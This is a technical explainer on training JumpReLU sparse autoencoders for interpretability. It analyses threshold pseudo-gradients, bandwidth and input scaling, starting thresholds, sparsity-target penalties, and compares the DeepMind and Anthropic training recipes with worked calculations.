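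For example, suppose that θ = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, and that in a batch of 1,000 tokens, 40 pre-activations fall in the window, 20 on each side of the threshold. Suppose also that all the tokens are ideal, with about 0.3 left to explain. The 20 tokens below the threshold each have $I$ = 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, and the 20 above have $I$ = 0. The sum of $I - \lambda$ over the 40 tokens is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, and dividing by $N\varepsilon$ = 100 gives 0.016. In the exact formula, the density is 40/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.4 and the benefit is 0.09, so the slope is also (0.09 − 0.05) × 0.4 = 0.016. Because the slope is positive, gradient descent lowers the threshold towards $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22.

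### Few samples, little bias

A real batch provides far less information than this. With DeepMind's batch size and a window of 0.001, we expect 4,096 × 0.001 × $p(\theta)$ tokens in a latent's window, or about four times the density at the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* gives no densities, but we can estimate them roughly. DeepMind scales the activations so that their mean squared length is 1, and a single latent usually accounts for only part of an activation. Suppose that a latent's activations are spread evenly over a range of width 0.1 above its threshold, and that the density just below the threshold is similar. An average latent in an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 70 is active on about 0.05% of tokens.

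| Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Assumed density near θ | Expected tokens in the window per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.05% | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The densities could easily be wrong several-fold. Interference probably adds tokens just below the threshold, and many latents are weakly active more often than strongly active. Still, an average latent would get a threshold gradient from only about one batch in 50, which is consistent with the DeepMind team's remark that few pre-activations fall in the window.

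A count with an expected value of 4 typically varies by 2, so the density estimate for even the most active latent in the table is off by about 50% on a typical batch. Which side of the threshold each token falls on adds more noise. When an ideal latent's threshold has settled at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, a token just below it has $I - \lambda = \lambda$ and a token just above it has $I - \lambda = -\lambda$. These tokens push the threshold equally hard in opposite directions, and the pushes average to zero only over many tokens.

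Training can tolerate this noise because the thresholds move slowly. At DeepMind's learning rate, a threshold of 0.024 takes at least about 600 steps to move one window width. Over those steps, the latent active on 1% of tokens would receive about 240 informative tokens. The average latent would receive only about 12, but over the full 8 billion training tokens it would receive about 40,000. DeepMind's team also tried larger batches and momentum, which should both reduce the noise, but neither helped much. This suggests that noise did not limit their SAEs, although they reported no figures.

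A wider window would include more tokens but add some bias, because tokens further from the threshold are less like those at it. According to Chen, the random error of a kernel density estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N\varepsilon}$, while the bias for a smooth density grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the window therefore cuts the random error by about 30% and quadruples the bias. Where the density is discontinuous, the bias is larger and grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

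The threshold's gradient contains this kind of jump, because $I$ falls from $2\theta^2$ to 0 at the threshold. The effect is easy to calculate for an ideal latent whose pre-activations are evenly spread across the window and equal the amount left to explain. For tokens below the threshold, that amount is slightly less than $\theta$, so the average of $I$ over the window is $\theta^2 - \theta\varepsilon/4$, a little below the true benefit. For λ = 0.0006, the threshold should settle at 0.0245, but it settles at 0.0246 with DeepMind's window of 0.001 and at 0.0271 with a window of 0.02.

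An uneven density can have the opposite effect. If 60% of the tokens in the window are below the threshold, where $I$ is about $2\theta^2$, the average is $1.2\theta^2$ and the threshold settles at 0.0224. The density is more likely to be this uneven across a wide window than a narrow one, so DeepMind's narrow window probably gives a slope with little bias but a lot of noise.

### What the derivation leaves open

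The slope formula is exact if the pre-activations have a density and the rest of the loss varies smoothly around the threshold. The estimate converges to the exact slope only as ε shrinks to zero while the number of tokens in the window grows without bound. With 0.02 tokens in the window per batch, the theory implies that the updates point roughly the right way on average, but it implies little about any single update.

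The derivation also covers only the thresholds. Raising a latent's encoder bias activates the latent on the same tokens as lowering its threshold, so the true slope of the average loss with respect to the bias includes the negative of the slope with respect to the threshold. DeepMind's method leaves this term out. For the bias, the omission stops mattering once the threshold has settled, because the term is then zero.

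For the encoder weights, the omitted term is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(I - \lambda)\,x \mid \pi = \theta\big]\,p(\theta)$$

which need not be zero even then. Suppose a latent is equally often at its threshold in legal text and in computer code, and is worth more than λ in the first and less than λ in the second. The benefits can average exactly λ, which leaves the threshold where it is, yet turning the encoder direction towards the legal text would lower the average loss. The omitted term would turn it that way. So the combined update to an SAE's parameters does not follow the gradient of the average loss, even with unlimited data and a tiny window.

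Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem. They compare it to a TopK SAE, where the activation function alone enforces sparsity. Noise may be why pseudo-derivatives for the other parameters worked less well in their tests, since the missing term would adjust thousands of encoder weights for each latent using the same few tokens.

Even an exact slope describes the loss only near the current threshold, so following it can miss a lower loss elsewhere. In the overlapping-distributions example, with the feature present on 10% of tokens and λ close to zero, the slope is zero at 1.79 and again at 3.55. The absent-feature distribution is wider, so above 3.55 most tokens at the threshold are noise again. A threshold starting above 3.55 would keep rising until the latent was dead, even though the loss is much lower at 1.79. Starting with a low threshold avoids this problem,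 but the derivation doesn't rule out others.

A correct threshold also doesn't make a latent meaningful. If two features nearly always occur together in similar proportions, a single latent pointing along their sum adds λ to the loss on each token where they occur, while two separate latents add 2λ and barely improve the reconstruction. Training would then favour the merged latent, and the slope formula would give it the right threshold for minimising the loss. Whether low loss goes with recovering the model's own features has to be tested separately, by experiment.

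### Other ways to get a gradient through a step

Most straight-through estimators have a weaker justification than the one for JumpReLU thresholds. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version treats a hard threshold as the identity function in the backward pass, so every input receives a gradient, however far it is from the threshold. They called this "clearly a biased estimator" and said that its sign is right for a single layer of neurons but not guaranteed to be right when there are more layers.

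Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with gates that switched on about 10% of its hidden units for each image. Gates trained with the straight-through estimator, which is biased, had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven methods they tried. Ordinary rectifier gates had an error of 1.60%, and an unbiased estimator they derived for random on-off neurons gave 1.89%. A biased estimator can therefore train a better network than an unbiased one, so the theory behind JumpReLU's gradient isn't enough to show that JumpReLU SAEs will be better.

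Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, asked when following such a gradient lowers the average loss. They analysed a small two-layer network with on-off activations and normally distributed inputs, and compared three replacements for the missing derivative. The derivatives of the ReLU and of a ReLU capped at 1 both give an average gradient that never points against the true one. With small enough steps and unlimited data, training with either lowers the loss until it reaches a local minimum or a saddle point. The identity function's derivative has no such guarantee, because the average gradient it gives can stay large at a local minimum and push training away.

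Yin and colleagues saw the same failure in a larger network, a 20-layer image classifier whose activations could take only 16 values. It reached 91% accuracy with the capped ReLU's derivative, 87% with the plain ReLU's and 54% with the identity's. When they started from either of the two good solutions and switched to the identity's derivative, the loss rose within 20 passes through the data, even at a tiny learning rate. Their theorem shows that a pseudo-gradient can point in a useful direction, whereas the JumpReLU derivation also gives its size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues did not connect straight-through estimators with kernel density estimation.

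Another approach smooths the steps with artificial noise. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) penalised the number of nonzero weights in a network by giving each weight, or group of weights, a random gate. During training, they drew a random number for each gate, stretched its range from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1, and clipped the result to between 0 and 1, so that a gate is exactly zero some of the time. The expected number of nonzero gates is a sum of probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters of the noise, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

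Louizos and colleagues rejected straight-through estimators for training with an L0 penalty because their gradients are biased. This objection is weaker for JumpReLU thresholds, because the bias in their gradients shrinks as the window narrows. Louizos and colleagues also had to add noise to smooth the L0 count, since their gates apply to weights and don't depend on the input, so averaging over the data would not smooth it. A JumpReLU latent is active on some tokens and not on others, so the natural spread of its pre-activations smooths the average L0 count while the forward pass stays deterministic.

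One can still read the JumpReLU pseudo-derivatives as a noise method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a replacement derivative can approximate the true gradient of a noisy version of the network. If one jittered a threshold at random within a window of width ε, the average of the step function over the jitter would be a ramp. Its slope, $-1/\varepsilon$ inside the window and zero outside it, is exactly the pseudo-derivative used for L0. For JumpReLU itself the match is approximate, because the jittered version has slope $-z/\varepsilon$ instead of $-\theta/\varepsilon$, but $z$ and $\theta$ are nearly equal inside a narrow window.

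The most similar earlier sparse autoencoder is Taggart's *ProLU* (2024), which also trained a threshold for each latent with pseudo-gradients. A ProLU latent passes on its input $m$ unchanged if both $m$ and $m + b$ are positive, so a negative $b$ acts as a threshold of $-b$. Taggart tried two pseudo-derivatives with respect to $b$, one equal to 1 whenever the latent is active and the other equal to $m$. Neither is limited to a window around the threshold. Tokens far above the threshold contribute as much as tokens close to it, or more, and tokens just below it contribute nothing. The slope of the average loss depends only on tokens at the threshold, so neither pseudo-derivative estimates it.

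Taggart trained these SAEs with an L1 penalty and found that they used fewer active latents than ReLU SAEs at a given fidelity, but was unsure why. The version with the derivative $m$ also changed the gradient for $m$, and Taggart recalled that using the pseudo-gradient only for $b$ worked significantly worse, the opposite of DeepMind's experience with JumpReLU. Taggart suspected that the pseudo-gradients happened to reduce L0 even though the loss contained L1. This was consistent with one check, in which ReLU SAEs were still among the best at every trade-off between L1 and squared error, the two quantities in the loss.

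Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their comparisons because Gao and colleagues had already found it less faithful than Gated and TopK SAEs at a given sparsity. The JumpReLU method replaced both Taggart's L1 penalty and the windowless gradient, so we can't tell from this ranking how much a better estimate of the slope contributed.

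## Bandwidth, starting threshold and input scale

Training thresholds with the pseudo-gradient requires choosing a window width ε and a starting threshold. Both choices depend on the size of the inputs. A window of 0.001 is a thousandth of the length of an activation of length 1, but a hundred-thousandth of one of length 100. DeepMind scales its activations to a mean squared length of 1 and sets both ε and the starting threshold to 0.001. Anthropic uses an ε of 2 for much longer inputs. The two windows differ by a factor of 2,000 as published, but by about 33 when the inputs are put on the same scale.

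### Windows that are too wide or too narrow

Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept the bandwidth ε and found that 0.001 worked well across models, layers and positions within a layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope*, DeepMind's public release of JumpReLU SAEs, that a large ε gave sparse SAEs that reconstructed less well than they could have. With a small ε, the thresholds failed to train at all and the SAEs were not sparse. Both papers report the sweep in a footnote without scores for the rejected values, so a reader can't tell whether 0.0005 or 0.003 would have done as well.

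A rough calculation shows that a narrow window can stall the thresholds. By the earlier estimate, an average latent in a 131,000-latent SAE gets about 40,000 informative tokens over a run of 8 billion. If the window were a hundred times narrower, it would get about 400. A small ε also makes each gradient larger, but Adam's rescaling cancels this. At DeepMind's settings, an isolated gradient after a long gap moves the logarithm of the threshold by about 0.0022. Even if all 400 gradients had the same sign, they would change the threshold by a factor of only 2.4. Early in training, many more pre-activations lie near the threshold, so the threshold would still move away from its starting value, then slow down as the latent became more selective.

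A wide window has the opposite effect. With a threshold of 0.024 and an ε of 0.1, for example, the window extends below zero and includes all the weak pre-activations that interference produces. The latent contributes little on these tokens, so the λ term dominates the gradient and pushes the threshold up. This would explain sparse SAEs with poor fidelity. Lowering λ could restore L0 but presumably not fidelity, because the upward push is stronger for latents with more interference and a single λ cannot correct each one separately.

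Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind used the same ε (0.001), learning rate and starting threshold for every SAE in *Gemma Scope*. The release includes more than 2,000 SAEs, with 16,000 to a million latents, for models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that an ε of 0.001 transfers between models and widths, although it doesn't show that 0.001 is the best value for any one of them.

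### Kernels, batch size and momentum

DeepMind published curves for one of these choices, the shape of the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the rectangle function with triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov kernels, which give more weight to tokens near the threshold. They trained the SAEs on 2 billion tokens, using the residual stream (the running sum passed from layer to layer) at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The trade-off between sparsity and fidelity hardly changed. This is a proper ablation, but it covers only one layer of one model.

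In their textbook forms, the four kernels have different spreads at the same ε, and the Gaussian's standard deviation is about 3.5 times the rectangle's. If DeepMind used those forms with the same ε, the comparison also suggests that widening the window roughly threefold did little harm. In the discussion under their announcement post, the team said they had expected the kernel to make little difference because the estimate is very noisy anyway.

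Larger batches and momentum didn't help much in the team's tests, but these results are weaker evidence about noise than they seem. The team held the total number of tokens constant, so a batch eight times larger meant one eighth as many updates. Unless the team raised the learning rate to compensate, the thresholds could move only an eighth as far, and any gain from less noisy gradients would have had to outweigh that loss. Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9 averages over only about ten batches. An average latent has 0.02 tokens in its window per batch, or 0.2 in ten batches, so momentum mostly spreads each token's gradient over several updates, with few others to average it with.

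A reader of the post suggested keeping the density estimate in memory across recent batches. The team thought sparse gradients were less of a problem than they seemed, because the penalty matters mainly for frequent latents, which may be active several times in a batch. They saw more promise in a separate bandwidth ε for each latent, suspecting that 0.001 was too narrow for some and too wide for others, but they had no reliable way to adapt the bandwidths during training.

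According to the scaling rules in Chen's tutorial, the best width for a smooth density is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of samples. If the bias grows in proportion to ε, as it does at a jump, the cube root applies instead. A latent active on 0.05% of tokens has 200 times fewer samples than one active on 10%, so its window should be about three to six times wider if the two densities have the same shape. This is a small difference compared with those between published recipes.

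### Scaling the inputs

If all the inputs become $s$ times longer, an SAE that reconstructs them just as well has pre-activations and thresholds $s$ times larger and a squared error $s^2$ times larger. Keeping training equivalent therefore requires multiplying ε by $s$ and λ by $s^2$. With DeepMind's settings left unchanged for activations of length 100, an ε of 0.001 would act like 0.00001 on DeepMind's scale, and a λ of 0.0006 would act like 0.00000006. Either reduction makes the SAE less sparse. A smaller mismatch arises because the biases also need to become $s$ times larger, but Adam moves them at the same speed on any scale.

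Lieberum and colleagues normalise their inputs for this reason. They report that raw activation lengths vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and between positions within a layer. For each SAE, they divide all activations by one fixed number, which preserves differences between tokens. After training, they build the scaling into the SAE's parameters so that users can feed in raw activations. A threshold read from a released SAE may therefore be on a very different scale from its starting value of 0.001.

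Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* that SAEs trained on raw Gemma-2-2B activations were stable in shallow layers and increasingly unstable in deeper ones. Dividing the activations by their global standard deviation restored stable training across layers. This comparison supports normalisation, but it doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. The paper compares several kinds of SAE, and its JumpReLU SAEs use an L1 penalty. A poorly scaled λ or learning rate could also produce the same symptoms as a poorly scaled ε.

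A single scale factor works best when most tokens have activations of similar length, which is not true of every model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few token positions have extremely large values. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance of the activations. If one token in a hundred had an activation 100 times longer than the rest, the mean squared length would be about 101 times the squared length of an ordinary token. DeepMind's normalisation would then give ordinary tokens a length of 0.1, and a window of 0.001 would be ten times wider relative to them than intended. Dividing by the mean length would distort less, since the outliers only double it.

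Dropping the outliers before computing the scale is one way round this. In Gemma Scope, DeepMind left out padding and the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. That may be enough for some models. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position of each text cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. With every position included, the two Gemma 2 models had the lowest shares of the ten models tested, at 70% and 78%, so DeepMind's evidence that its settings transfer comes from models that are relatively easy to normalise.

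### The starting threshold

Rajamanoharan and colleagues list 0.001 as a starting threshold that worked for models ranging from a single-layer model to Gemma 2 9B, but they don't describe a sweep over other values. We can calculate the effect of this threshold from the initial weights.

When training starts, the biases are zero and each latent's encoder direction is a random unit vector. In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, the inner product of such a vector with an activation of length 1 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or about 0.017. A threshold of 0.001 is only 0.06 standard deviations above zero, so about 48% of latents exceed it. An SAE with 131,000 latents therefore starts with an L0 of roughly 62,000 and becomes sparse during training. Initially, a latent has on average about 100 tokens per batch in its window, compared with an estimated 0.02 for an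 average trained latent. This makes the threshold gradients far less noisy at the start, when the thresholds are furthest from their final values.

A starting threshold that is too high is much riskier than one that is too low. A threshold of 0.1 would be six standard deviations above zero, so the whole SAE would be expected to produce less than one latent activation in total across a batch of 4,096 tokens. Almost no latent would receive a gradient for its weights or its threshold, and training could hardly begin. For inputs of length $\sqrt{3584}$, however, 0.1 would be a low starting value.

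A threshold that starts at 0.001 must rise 24-fold to reach 0.024, where an ideal latent settles when λ is 0.0006. At DeepMind's learning rate, this takes at least 45,000 updates, or about 190 million tokens. That is about 2% of a run of 8 billion tokens, but it can be too slow for a small experiment. In 20,000 updates at the same learning rate, the threshold could at most quadruple, to 0.004. A short run therefore needs a higher starting threshold or a higher learning rate for the thresholds.

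### Anthropic's window on the same scale

In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) scale Anthropic's activations to a mean length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. On this scale, the inner product of an activation with a random unit vector has a standard deviation of about 1. For $n$ = 3,584, the mean length is 59.9, so DeepMind's 0.001 becomes about 0.06. This conversion assumes that activations vary little in length, because DeepMind fixes the mean squared length and Anthropic fixes the mean length.

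| | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| ε as published | 0.001 | 2 |
| ε for inputs of length 59.9 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Starting threshold for inputs of length 59.9 | 0.06 | 1.1 or 0.1 |
| Length of decoder columns | fixed at 1 | free, about 0.58 at the start |
| Active latents at the start, with 131,000 in all | about 62,000 | about 10,000 |
| Tokens per batch | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Adam's momentum setting | 0 | 0.9 |

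The ratio of 33 is accurate only if the two SAEs' decoder columns have the same length. Multiplying each window by the column length corrects for this. Anthropic's columns start with a length of about 0.58, so its window is effectively 1.15, or 19 times DeepMind's. After that, the ratio changes as the columns grow or shrink, and it differs from latent to latent.

The window is even wider relative to the pre-activations at the start of training. Anthropic initialises the encoder as the transpose of the decoder multiplied by $n/m$, where $m$ is the number of latents. For 131,000 latents and 3,584 coordinates, the initial pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 0.016. A window of 2 then includes nearly every token for every latent, so early threshold gradients average over nearly the whole batch and provide little information about the tokens at the threshold. The window becomes more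 selective as the encoder weights grow.

The windows can also be compared with the size of a typical activation. If an input of length 59.9 were split equally among 70 active latents with perpendicular, unit-length decoder columns, each activation would be about 7. DeepMind's window would be less than 1% of that, and Anthropic's about 28%. If the density around the threshold were the same, Anthropic's wider window and larger batch would together give a latent roughly 270 times as many informative tokens per update. Anthropic therefore accepts more bias in exchange for much less noise.

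Both groups train usable SAEs, but that doesn't show which window is better. Conerly and colleagues say they have not extensively ablated their choices and offer the recipe as a starting point. They also replace the L0 penalty and send pseudo-gradients to the encoder, so DeepMind's finding that a large ε harms fidelity may not hold for their loss. Using either ε in the other recipe would be untested, even after converting the scale.

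The starting threshold in Anthropic's recipe is ambiguous. Conerly and colleagues define $t$ as the logarithm of the threshold and say that $t$ starts at 0.1. Read literally, this gives a starting threshold of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. If they meant that the threshold itself starts at 0.1, then $t$ starts at about −2.3.

The ambiguity affects how strongly latents are active at first, but not how many are active. Anthropic sets each latent's encoder bias from a sample of data so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input, whatever the threshold. But an active latent's activation is at least as large as its threshold. With decoder columns of length 0.58 in random directions, 10,000 activations of 1.1 add up to a vector of length about 64, which is longer than the input. With activations of 0.1, the length is about 6, so the lower threshold would give a much smaller initial error. The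 literal reading of 1.1 has the advantage that its initial window, from 0.1 to 2.1, excludes negative pre-activations. With a threshold of 0.1, the window would run from −0.9 to 1.1, and Anthropic's formulas contain no ReLU to remove the negative part. Both values are probably worth trying when copying the recipe.

Artificial data can also come on either scale. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations with 768 coordinates and a mean length of 28, matching layer 10 of the language model Pythia-160m. Since $\sqrt{768}$ is 27.7, these inputs are already on Anthropic's scale without normalisation. DeepMind's window of 0.001 would become 0.028 on this scale, so leaving it at 0.001 would make it 28 times too narrow.

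### A collapse, and thresholds set by calibration

Poorly chosen starting thresholds can cause problems even in methods that don't use ε. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design, trained at Amazon, in which latents can be positive or negative, with a threshold on each side of zero. The thresholds receive ordinary gradients, without ε, from a penalty on pre-activations beyond them and from an auxiliary reconstruction term, as in a Gated SAE. Wieciech and colleagues froze the thresholds for the first 17.8% of training, which gave the directions time to develop before the thresholds changed.

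Some of these SAEs still failed badly. Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model, at eight penalty levels with three runs at each level. The worst had an FVU of 5.3, more than five times the error of always predicting the mean. In three of the 24 runs, loss recovered was below 50%. The SAEs with half as many latents all had an FVU of 0.015 or less.

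The half-width SAEs also reset the thresholds of dead latents during training, so width may not explain the difference. Wieciech and colleagues report that combining these resets with small starting thresholds prevents the collapse at full width in their design, though the combined result doesn't show how much each change contributes. It indirectly supports starting with low thresholds in JumpReLU SAEs, because a latent whose threshold is too high to reach gets no gradient in either design.

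Another option is to set thresholds from the data instead of relying on gradients to learn them. Delisle and Tan trained a JumpReLU variant whose thresholds they initialised from the data and recalibrated periodically. Its mean L0 ranged from 64.7 to 66.4 across eight language models, close to the 64 that their TopK SAEs used. ReLU SAEs whose L1 penalty they had tuned towards the same L0 were further from it, at 49.2 on GPT-2 and 74.0 on Gemma-2-2B.

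The recalibrated SAEs resembled BatchTopK SAEs, which apply TopK's limit to a whole batch instead of to each token. Delisle and Tan measured the share of latents whose decoder direction reappeared in a second SAE trained from a different random start. In all eight models, the two designs' shares were within three percentage points of each other. Calibration is attractive for runs as short as their 20,000 updates because the thresholds don't have to move slowly from a guessed starting value. But choosing a threshold only to produce a given L0 ignores how much the latent improves the reconstruction.

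## Losses with a sparsity target, and penalties that also train the encoder

With the original loss, a user who wants 50 active latents per token has to guess λ, train an SAE, check its L0 and try again. DeepMind and others have since used penalties that push L0 toward a chosen value. Anthropic instead replaced the L0 count with a smooth penalty whose gradient also reaches the encoder.

### Aiming at a chosen L0

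Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a sparsity target in *Jumping Ahead* itself. Writing $L$ for L0 and $L^\star$ for the target, they replaced the L0 term with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{L}{L^\star} - 1\right)^2$$

The same pseudo-derivatives train the thresholds, because $L$ is still a sum of step functions. What changes is the cost of one more active latent, which is the derivative of the penalty with respect to $L$:

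$$\frac{2\lambda}{L^\star}\left(\frac{L}{L^\star} - 1\right)$$

In the original loss, the marginal penalty for activating another latent is always λ. With a sparsity target, this penalty is zero when the number of active latents equals the target, and it grows as the number rises above the target. Below the target it is negative, so activating more latents lowers the sparsity term.

An SAE trained this way should settle slightly above its target, because the penalty has zero slope at the target, while extra active latents would still improve the reconstruction. The gap can be small. With a target of 70 and λ = 1, the value DeepMind used, the penalty's slope at an L0 of 71.5 is 0.0006 per active latent, which equals the λ in the earlier examples. DeepMind trained SAEs with this loss on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their L0s ended close to the targets, and their fidelity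 at a given L0 was similar to that of SAEs trained with the original loss.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, DeepMind's suite for the Gemma 3 models, use the same parabola with a different scale:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,(L - L^\star)^2$$

Its derivative is $4\lambda(L/L^\star - 1)$. The three penalties compare as follows:

| L0 | Cost of one more latent, original loss | *Jumping Ahead*, with target | *Gemma Scope 2* |
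|---|---|---|---|
| half the target | λ | −λ/L* | −2λ |
| at the target | λ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 times the target | λ | 0.5λ/L* | λ |
| twice the target | λ | 2λ/L* | 4λ |

McDougall and colleagues say the factor $2/L^\star$ is meant to make the gradient roughly match the original penalty's at twice the target. The printed formula gives four times that gradient there, and the two gradients match at 1.25 times the target. A factor of $1/(2L^\star)$ would give exactly λ at twice the target, so the fraction may be a misprint. Anyone copying a λ from one version of the formula to the other would be off by a factor of four.

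With either factor, the penalty depends only on the relative difference between L0 and its target. The suite's targets run from 10 to 150, and under the *Jumping Ahead* formula, the same λ would give a gradient with respect to L0 that is 15 times smaller at a target of 150 than at 10, for the same relative excess. SAEs with more active latents need a smaller penalty per latent, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

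### Squaring each token's count, or the average

Both papers write the penalty for a single activation $x$. Read literally, the loss squares each token's distance from the target and then averages over tokens, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{L}{L^\star}-1\right)^2\right] = \left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{L^\star}-1\right)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(L)}{L^{\star 2}}$$

The last term penalises differences in the number of latents used on each token. Suppose the target is 70, and an SAE uses 20 latents on a comma and 120 on a dense technical term. The average is on target, but with λ = 1 the penalty on each token is 0.51. Using one more latent on the technical term raises the penalty by about 0.02, and using one more on the comma lowers it by about 0.02. Both changes are over 30 times the 0.0006 penalty in the earlier examples.

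The SAE can't fully equalise the number of active latents across tokens, because each latent has the same threshold on every token. But latents that are active mainly in dense text would get higher thresholds, and those active mainly on simple tokens would get lower ones. The number of active latents would then vary less, and that variation is a main attraction of JumpReLU over TopK. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, lists this variation as a benefit of JumpReLU and uses the original L0 penalty.

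Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring removes the variance term almost entirely. Every token then has the same penalty per active latent, as in the original loss, and only the size of that penalty changes during training. The copy of Dictionary Learning discussed earlier works this way. DeepMind doesn't say which order its code follows, but averaging first is more likely, because McDougall and colleagues describe their aim as a specific "expected sparsity" and DeepMind found that fidelity stayed about the same, as one would expect from that order.

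### Adjusting λ during training

Another way to reach a target is to keep the original penalty and let a controller adjust λ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply λ by a number $m$ that they update after every batch. They smooth the measured L0 over roughly the last hundred batches, then raise $m$ if the smoothed value is above the target and lower $m$ if it is below. The change in $m$ depends on the relative error. It is 0.023% per batch at an error of 10% and never exceeds 0.03%, so doubling λ takes at least 2,300 batches, about 1% of one of their training runs.

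L0 responds to a change in λ only after a delay, so a controller can easily overshoot. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the adjustment 100 times smaller whenever L0 is already moving towards the target. They also keep $m$ between 0.01 and 100.

A quadratic penalty pushes L0 down only while L0 exceeds the target. The controller can maintain this pressure at the target, because $m$ rises while L0 is too high and holds its value when the error reaches zero. It also keeps the penalty for activating a latent the same across tokens. However, the controller adds extra constants, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned on synthetic data.

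The sparsity target can also change during training. McDougall and colleagues build SAE-like models that span several layers and initialize them with latents from trained single-layer SAEs. The combined L0 is initially far above what they want, so they start with a high target and lower it over 50,000 steps to keep training stable.

### A target missed under noise

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) gives an example of a target penalty failing to control L0. In a variational SAE, the encoder produces a mean and a noise level for each latent, and the SAE adds noise before deciding which latents are active. Baker and Li trained JumpReLU versions with 2,048 latents on a one-layer language model, using the relative squared penalty from *Jumping Ahead* with a target L0 of 256. They repeated most settings with 13 random seeds.

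Without noise, L0 ended at 269.5, about 5% above the target, which is the direction the slope of the penalty predicts. It stayed near 270 with noise levels up to about 0.14, rose to 331 at 0.22, then fell to 203 at 0.37 and 122 at 0.61. Reconstruction also got much worse, as FVU rose from about 0.08 without noise to 0.66 at the highest noise level.

Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty can lower the thresholds. This is plausible, especially in runs of only 10,000 updates, but it doesn't explain the rise to 331. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary training, because ordinary JumpReLU SAEs contain no such noise and a target of one latent in eight is unusually dense. It does show that a target in the loss influences the thresholds without guaranteeing that the SAE meets the target, whereas a TopK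 SAE would have used 256 latents by construction.

### Anthropic's recipe

Conerly and colleagues published Anthropic's recipe in January 2025. Its loss has three terms:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i\,\|d_i\|\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|d_i\|$$

The second term replaces the L0 count. It depends on the product $f_i\|d_i\|$, which is the length of what latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Call this length $a$. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With Anthropic's $c$ = 4, a latent with $a$ = 1 already pays 99.9% of the full penalty:

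| Length $a$ | Penalty, as a multiple of λ_S | Slope on an active latent | Average push on a threshold at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.42 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 6.00 |

With Anthropic's input scaling, a typical activation is well above 1. At that size, the penalty effectively counts active features and causes no shrinkage. Below about 0.5, it behaves more like an L1 penalty and pushes activations down.

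The tanh penalty's gradient reaches the encoder through JumpReLU, which passes gradients back wherever a latent is active. It also reaches the decoder columns, since their lengths are part of $a$. In DeepMind's version, the step function blocks both routes. But the tanh penalty has a noticeable effect on the encoder only when activations are weak. Conerly and colleagues call λ_S = 20 a reasonable default, although they also mention values around 10. At 20, a latent that contributes a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction removes at most 4 from the squared error if it doesn't overlap with the others, but adds 20 to the penalty, so it should be off. The slope of tanh at that length is about two millionths, so the encoder gets practically no signal to weaken the latent, and only a rising threshold can switch it off.

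The last column of the table shows the push on that threshold, which is too strong when the threshold is high. Backpropagation multiplies JumpReLU's pseudo-derivative by the slope of tanh at the latent's output. That slope is usually tiny just above the threshold, where the output is $\theta$, and at its maximum just below, where the output is 0. Assuming a narrow window with equally many tokens on both sides, the average push is $2a(1 + \text{sech}^2\,4a)$ times λ_S, where $a$ is now the length at the threshold. The true slope would use the second column in place of that factor. The two agree for low thresholds, but at a length of 3 the push is six times too strong.

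In DeepMind's loss, averaging the two sides of the threshold gives the right answer because the reconstruction error is quadratic. The same averaging fails for tanh, so by the printed formulas, Anthropic's pseudo-gradient doesn't estimate the slope of its own average loss, and the pressure for sparsity grows as a threshold rises. That growing pressure might help L0 fall quickly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

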